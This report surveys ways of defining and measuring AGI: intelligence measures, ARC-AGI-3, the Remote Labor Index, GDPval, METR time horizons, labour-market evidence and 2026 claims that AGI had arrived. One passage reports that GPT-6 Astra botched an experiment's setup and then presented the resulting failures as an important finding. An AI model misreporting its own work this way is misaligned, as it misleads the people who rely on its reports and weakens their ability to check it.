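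The choice of method affects how close a system appears to be to the threshold, but not the threshold itself, because a system that gets full marks on everything scores 100 per cent by all three methods. The claim that GPT-5 was "more than halfway to AGI" relies on the average. Full marks are also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. *A Definition of AGI* describes 100 per cent as mastery of everything tested, which few people with degrees would achieve.

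A more basic objection is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may vary in other ways. People who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be better at following a complicated argument, so a digit test is informative about a person, but a one-line computer program can repeat a million digits without being able to follow any argument. Morris and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that tests designed for people might not measure the same thing in a computer. *A Definition of AGI* partly guards against this by testing many narrow abilities and by asking testers to reword questions in case a model has seen them before. It also acknowledges that its examples are specific to English, that other weights would be reasonable, and that the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

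### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), among them Legg and Morris, set out a newer Google DeepMind framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They criticise earlier measures, including that of Hendrycks and his co-authors, for covering too little of human thought and lacking solid comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten items, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics is not a separate item, and speed is measured separately from the list. The differences between the two expert groups' lists suggest that any such list is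 partly a matter of convenience, and Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point.

Testers give a system a wide range of tasks that it can't have seen before. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Then they work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each of ten faculties. They don't combine the ten scores into a total, because a total could hide a zero on one faculty.

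A profile still needs a cut-off before it can define AGI. Burnell and colleagues discuss a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Such a system would be much better than an average human, because most people are below the median at something. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them (0.5 to the tenth power). The true share is larger because people who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others. This standard is still far easier to meet than Competent AGI. Both use the 50th percentile, but this one compares the system with ordinary adults instead of specialists.

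The paper profiles only imaginary systems, and its framework can't yet produce a complete profile of a real one. Few good tests exist for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real settings. A system that scores low on planning would probably have trouble with long projects, but nobody has established what score those projects require.

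Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole AI product, which includes both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. They recommend this partly because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that the same model then oddly counts as more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Also, if a system answers history questions by searching the internet, the test no longer measures its memory. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the human participants the same tools.

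### Universal intelligence

Legg's earliest proposal makes no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit human intelligence and any other kind, and that would be formal, objective and usable as a test. Their idea is that an intelligent agent achieves its goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a single number:

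Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

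The weights implement Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They also keep the sum finite, even though there are infinitely many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, which no real computer could run.

The phrase "shortest computer program" causes a problem because a program's length depends on the programming language. To use the formula, someone has to choose a language, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. In language 1, the maze takes 2 bits and the card game 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. In language 2, the lengths are swapped. Agent X earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent Y earns 0.3 and 0.9.

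| Reference machine | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 (the maze is simpler) | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Language 2 (the card game is simpler) | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Neither agent has changed, but X is the more intelligent one in the first row and Y is in the second. A well-known theorem shows that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator between the languages has a fixed length. But this limit is loose. If the translator is 100 bits long, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 2^100. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI behave terribly, and concluded that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

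*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weights for a different reason. It supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. The objection is reasonable, since an environment doesn't become more common or more important when a short program can simulate it. The environments people care about, such as hospitals and courtrooms, are extremely complex, so the formula would give them almost no weight.

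The measure is also very hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is computable only in the limit, meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to the true value but can never establish how close it is. They built a rough version by sampling environments. Even a perfect calculation would only rank agents, so anyone who wanted to use the measure to define AGI would have to choose a threshold score, probably by measuring people.

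### A threshold that depends on the mix of tasks

Universal intelligence was meant to be a measure that didn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI*, a 2026 paper by Angshul Majumdar, argues that no such measure is possible. It treats "this system is AGI" as an incomplete statement, like "this town is to the left", until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. In these terms, choosing a reference machine is one way of deciding how often each task occurs.

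Majumdar also argues that tiny shifts in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. If the standard is success on 95 per cent of office tasks, a system that succeeds on 95.5 per cent passes. But if that system always fails at tasks involving handwriting, and these rise from 2 to 3 per cent of the total, its success rate falls to 94.5 per cent and it no longer counts as AGI. The argument is correct, but it applies to any pass mark, including a driving test's. It is a good reason to report the success rate and the mix of tasks along with whether the system passed.

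Another of his results is that no computer program could correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is AGI. He derives this from classic theorems about what programs can find out about other programs. The practical consequences are limited, because a tester doesn't need certainty about every possible system. Someone who draws 1,000 tasks at random and finds that a system completes 970 of them can estimate its success rate to within about one percentage point, but can't extend that estimate to a different mix of tasks.

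### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because skill is only the product of intelligence and developers can create skill without it. A chess program can beat every human because its programmers gave it good rules or because it has played millions of games against itself, but in his view neither makes it intelligent.

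He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The core of his formula is a fraction, calculated for each task and then averaged. The numerator is the difficulty of generalising, meaning how far the task differs from what the system has already met. The denominator is the system's priors (the knowledge it started with) plus its experience (the practice it had). So if two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent at learning such games, provided neither already knew a similar one.

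The bottom of the fraction is hard to measure because nobody knows how to quantify the relevant knowledge of a language model that has read much of the internet. To get around this, Chollet designed tasks for which such knowledge should be useless. In each task of his first test, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. People take about 30 seconds per task on average. The tasks assume only things that small children understand, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

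*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, is favorable to the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. The definition is also a poor guide to whether a system can do a fixed basket of paid work, because a system that needed a billion documents to learn tax law could still prepare tax returns. Learning speed matters more if the basket changes over time, because someone has to learn each new kind of job. If machines learned new tasks as quickly as people, displaced workers would have much less time in their new jobs before machines could do those too.

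### ARC-AGI-3

The first two versions of the test stopped being useful. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the probable cause. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, until hardly any puzzle in the test is new to it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct numbers for the puzzle's colours, although the instructions had not given them. This strongly suggests that its training included such puzzles.

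ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for the player's move, so quick reactions don't help.

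The score measures efficiency. For each level, the scorers divide the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. If the person took 10 moves and the AI took 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error. This matters because Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, found that a systematic search with no learning solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early preview, many more than the language models of the time.

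The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The number of moves to beat comes only from players who completed the level. A typical person would therefore score well below 100 per cent. The human standard is that of a fairly good player, which is higher than "human-level" suggests.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. A system that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly. In July, the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra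 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### One model, two scores

The two results come from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation uses for every company's models so that it can compare them. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that includes OpenAI's own context-management features, which control what information stays available to the model as a session gets longer.

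Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level but used 26 per cent more moves than the human standard would get the same score as Astra, 62.7 per cent. So could a system that played some games perfectly and never finished others. The total doesn't show which of these happened, so it doesn't mean that Astra failed more than a third of the games. The average of ten abilities has the same weakness.

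A harness can raise a model's score in ways that reveal little about the model. In early tests, researchers built harnesses after studying three of the public games. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one. On another, it scored 0 per cent either way. The researchers had in effect supplied a strategy that worked only for some games. So *ARC-AGI-3* originally excluded harnesses from official scores, because it held that a real AGI would not need special help with each new task.

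That explanation doesn't fit Astra's 99.9 per cent well, since an average that high requires success in practically every game. More likely, Astra could already work out the rules, but with the Standard harness it lost track of some of what it had learned. If so, the 37-point gap mostly reflects memory, on which GPT-5 had scored zero in 2025, and better software around the model was enough to make up for that weakness, at least in short games.

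The lower score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same support. The higher score is better for judging what a complete system can do, which is what Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring and what an employer would care about. That score would be less impressive if OpenAI had tuned the features to games of this kind, and more impressive if they help equally with any long task. The test defines success as matching human efficiency on unfamiliar games. Astra roughly meets that standard with one harness and clearly misses it with the other.

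The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it did not design its test to settle that question. It says the test measures what people can still learn more efficiently than machines, so it expects to replace each version once AI catches up. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions of this type can become too narrow and end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle. The games also test learning over a very short period. Their designers intended people to finish each one in about 20 minutes, while learning a job usually takes months and involves other people, written documents and mistakes that cannot be undone.

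## How much paid cognitive work can AI systems do now?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so an obvious way to test a system against that definition is to give it work that somebody has paid for and see whether the result is good enough. Several groups now do this, and their results differ widely. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, matched or beat professionals on 71 per cent of the tasks in one test and 2.5 per cent of the projects in another.

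### The Remote Labor Index

The lower score comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and collected 550 of their past projects. They added some work from other sources and discarded unsuitable projects, which left 240. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the product that a professional delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

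The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were much larger, so the averages are 28.9 hours and $633. The projects total over 6,000 hours and about $144,000, or less than $25 an hour. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

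An AI system gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes if it is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a checklist, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

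Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale Labs' leaderboard page, reports that they agree 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the judging is reliable, because almost all the work failed when the index began. Two judges who each passed 3 per cent of the work at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time.

The best score has risen very quickly.

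| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

The last figure comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which reports the leaderboard of 10 November. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, also describes a large gain on the index but doesn't give the number. Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent, but evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

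The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which fits the table. That pace has to slow soon, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83 per cent and the next would take it past 100. The top score is also not typical of AI systems in general. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8 per cent, a difference of one project. Chance could move a score near 41 per cent by about 6 points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the next two is too small to rank them. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week after this ranking.

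Some of the rise probably comes from better harnesses. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more generous setup for the July models, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The new setup also added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction. A project that used the whole $150 would cost three-quarters of what the median freelancer charged.

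The automation rate also counts every project equally, whatever it cost. A system that completed only the cheaper half would score 50 per cent but earn at most $24,000, a sixth of the total value. Counting a job's tasks without weighting them has the same problem. Outsiders can't check most of the projects, since 230 of the 240 are private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in its collection of benchmarks.

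### What still fails, and why an AI judge missed it

Of the projects the first agents failed, 45.6 per cent were amateurish, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early, 17.6 per cent had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8 per cent had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views. Some projects failed in more than one way. The agents did best at making sound effects and logos, writing reports and finding data.

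By July, the failures were harder to spot. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but an expert could see that the prongs holding the stone were crude. Fable 5.2 seems to be much better at this kind of work. thezvi reports that it scored 75 per cent without tools on a separate test of computer-aided design, up from 49 per cent for the best earlier Claude model. The index contains a good deal of 3D and design work, so this improvement may explain part of Fable 5.2's jump on the index.

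Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the researchers built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions of the work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. They adjusted its pass mark until it agreed with human evaluators about four older systems, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3 per cent, and then used it to evaluate two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
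|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked models in nearly the right order but made the new ones look more than twice as good as they were. A bathroom design project shows how this can happen. The client asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file in the proper software, which AI agents are still bad at operating. The calibration couldn't correct for this because most of the older systems' work was bad enough to fail on sight.

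### GDPval

GPT-5.2's 71 per cent comes from GDPval, an OpenAI test (Patwardhan et al., 2025) that covers 44 occupations consisting mostly of knowledge work, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. An average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts from the same occupation compare a professional's work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer or call it a tie.

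In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported 38.8 per cent for GPT-5 and, three months later, 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 2.5 per cent, though the settings were not identical. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 by 32 points on the first test but by less than 1 point on the Remote Labor Index.

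Most of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mainly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at producing. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. The freelance projects in their own study include animation, architecture, audio and 3D models, and run from a client's brief to a finished product. These projects also have more steps where something can go wrong, and errors compound over a long job.

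GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also set different standards. A GDPval expert comparing two reports may prefer the AI's for its clear layout even if neither is ready to send to a client. In the Remote Labor Index, the human work is good enough by design, and the AI's has to reach that level. A GDPval score of 50 per cent would mean, if there were no ties, that a model is about as good as the professionals, but the same score on the Remote Labor Index would mean that it still fails half the time.

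OpenAI has since built an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but we can't tell from the gain alone how often professionals still do better. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the original GDPval with an AI judge, and Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on that version, according to thezvi. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, so a buyer could reasonably choose one system for reports and the other for 3D models.

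### When two-thirds of the work is a failed task

Scores also depend on whether a test gives partial credit. Agents' Last Exam tests AI systems on professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4 per cent with partial credit but fully passes only 45.9 per cent of the tasks.

Epoch AI tried a similar exercise on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

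The missing 35 per cent often contained the hardest part. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager who didn't check the setup would have drawn a false conclusion from the report. Finding such a mistake can take almost as long as doing the experiment, so a model that does two-thirds of a task well may save much less than two-thirds of the time.

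Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. When Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Eleven tasks at one small research institute are a narrow sample, and its staff may be unusually demanding. But they know exactly what they need from the work, and that knowledge is hard to reproduce in a test for the whole economy.

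### Time horizons

METR takes a different approach and measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, which took from a few seconds to many hours. They then had each model attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form:

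P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon refers to the time a person needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

Suppose h is one hour and b is 1, which is close to METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The model then completes half of all one-hour tasks, two-thirds of half-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. Extending the curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 36 seconds. An employer who wants to stop checking the work cares about the horizons at high success rates, which can be far shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. METR first estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude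 Opus 4.5 in late 2025, but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The 50 per cent estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20.

The method stops working for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has few that take people more than a day or two. In spring 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

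Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. A computer has to be able to check most of the answers, which favours work with a clear goal and no colleagues to consult. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. He points to OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, in which the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. This is good evidence that METR's horizons don't describe ordinary work, but weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because people tend to give a better model harder tasks, which would hold down its success rate.

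Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, also used task length to measure difficulty when he defined "t-AGI" in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to handle exams and much of white-collar work, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out plans such as founding a company. Under this definition, a system can be general for short tasks but not for long ones, which suits systems that answer well but lose track of large projects.

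METR's time horizon covers a much narrower set of tasks than Ngo's t, and it requires only that a system succeed at them, while Ngo requires the system to beat experts. Even a reliable 16-hour horizon in software would therefore not be enough to make a system a 16-hour AGI.

The Remote Labor Index raises a more basic problem for both ideas. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. In METR's formula, that makes b zero or below. If b is zero, the curve is flat and never crosses 50 per cent, so the model has no horizon. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a short piece of music or test a fast-moving video game. Within programming, length is a good guide to difficulty because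 long programs have more steps that can go wrong. Across occupations, difficulty depends more on whether a model can hear the music or operate the software. A system could therefore be far beyond a one-day AGI in one field but not yet a one-minute AGI in another.

### Adoption and employment

These tests measure whether AI can do the work, and use by firms is lower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. By August 2026, 22 per cent said they did, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. The share rose as soon as the Bureau asked about use in any business function. Both versions of the question count a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated its whole accounts department, so they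 measure how many firms use AI but not how much work it does.

The best-known evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. An August 2026 update put young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs at 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

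Critics think other causes may explain much of this. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting beginners. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm to remove shocks that affect a whole company, but this doesn't help if high interest rates make a firm cut junior programmers in particular. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found practically no effect on earnings or hours. But its data end in 2024, and an average over workers of all ages could hide a drop in hiring of junior workers.

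Much of the fall in young people's employment came before October 2025, when the best AI system could complete only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. If AI caused the fall, it can't have done so by taking over whole projects. Experienced staff may have worked faster with AI and needed fewer juniors, or managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do more of the work later. AI probably accounts for some of the fall, but nobody has shown how much.

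Data on freelancers, whose work most resembles the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, are no clearer. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations in the Netherlands fell from 13,000 to 11,000. But the country also began enforcing its rules against false self-employment more strictly, which is the main reason the total number of self-employed people fell by 62,000.

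### What a perfect score would mean

If a system scored 100 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a client with a clear brief and the right files could expect to get any of these kinds of work done without a freelancer. That would seriously threaten people who live on such commissions. But freelancers also find the client, work out what the client really wants, agree on a price and make changes when the client has second thoughts, and the test leaves all of this out. It leaves out even more of an employee's job, much of which depends on knowing the firm and its people. It also leaves out physical work, which takes up 46 per cent of American working hours. However, a system could replace freelancers without a perfect score, because a second freelancer with the same brief wouldn't always match the first one's work. The human level is therefore below 100 per cent, though nobody has measured it.

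A score of 100 per cent on GDPval would mean that experts in 44 occupations never preferred a colleague's work to the model's. Employers would then have little reason to pay people to write the kinds of documents GDPval tests from complete instructions. They would still need people to decide which document to write, gather the facts and take responsibility for the result. How many people this takes depends on how much of the old job consisted of writing, which GDPval does not measure. Work may also pile up at the next stage, as it has in studies where programmers produced far more code but their companies released only somewhat more software.

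METR's tasks would give the least information. A model that completed all of them would have no measurable time horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50 per cent. Employers could conclude that it can do almost any well-specified software task that takes a skilled person a day or two, but not that it can do a programmer's job, which often involves finding out over several months what the software should do.

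## By which definitions has the threshold already been crossed?

The best AI systems still fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But in 2026 the head of Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and four professors writing in *Nature* said that general AI had arrived. They used different standards, and some gave none.

### What Huang and Brockman claimed

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. According to Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, Fridman had asked about an AI system that could launch and run a company worth more than $1 billion. Huang accepted this standard but noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. His example was an app built by AI agents that becomes hugely popular and then fades. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia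 at zero.

Agents could meet this standard with very little ability if enough of them tried. An app's popularity depends a good deal on luck, so if people had millions of agents build apps, one might briefly be worth a billion dollars while nearly all the others failed.

On 7 September, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that this time he gave no definition or test. Without one, nobody can check the claim. He also had a commercial interest in it, although that doesn't make it false. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come, and TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* suggests that he was simply trying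 to sell more of them.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative. He said at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date AGI to about this time, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said that he personally thought "we're there". OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

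In the spring, Brockman thought he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, and he expected AI that could do almost any intellectual task involving a computer, though still unevenly. Astra doesn't clearly meet this standard. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a workflow with many steps.

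Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He expects that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't. This standard is much stricter than Brockman's, because a single gap is enough to fail it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks nobody can show that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to test it against. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

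### Is broad ability enough?

The most developed argument that AGI is already here is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in February by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). The four researchers work in philosophy, AI, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 paper and argue that he would have accepted today's systems as intelligent. They also argue that AI can do many of the intelligent things people do, and that the best systems aren't limited to one kind of problem.

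There is good evidence that models can pass at least a short form of Turing's test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, then had people chat by text for five minutes with it and a real person. They reported in 2025 that participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. But the test covers only conversation, so a system can pass it without being able to do most paid work, learn a job over several months or work unsupervised.

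*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". "General intelligence" is an everyday description that fits nearly every person, so someone could reasonably apply it to a chatbot and still deny that the chatbot has crossed the threshold that AI companies and forecasters talk about.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply more harshly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, that developers increasingly train their models for these tests, and that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In one study they cite, language models and people often agreed on how reliable news sources were, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models remained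 confident. This matters in practice because employers often need to know when the evidence is too weak to act on.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors are less convincing when they accuse Chen's group of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that economic definitions came later. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military operations. Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, which they also cite, doesn't support their point about processes, because it scores an agent only on the rewards the agent earns. Their best argument is that current systems are unreliable on new tasks, though several of the studies they cite tested models that are now outdated.

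### Harder tests

The AGI Society, which has an AGI conference and journal, published its review of Astra on 10 September. It compared the model with many tests that researchers have proposed, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026).

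This is largely because much of the evidence doesn't exist. For some of the tests, the AGI Society found results only for earlier GPT models, and for others it found nothing comparable. It also refused to credit Astra with the work of other systems. For example, OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow came from a more capable internal model. Excluding that work is right when judging a claim about Astra, but a definition that allows a collection of systems, as the Charter's wording seems to, could count both models.

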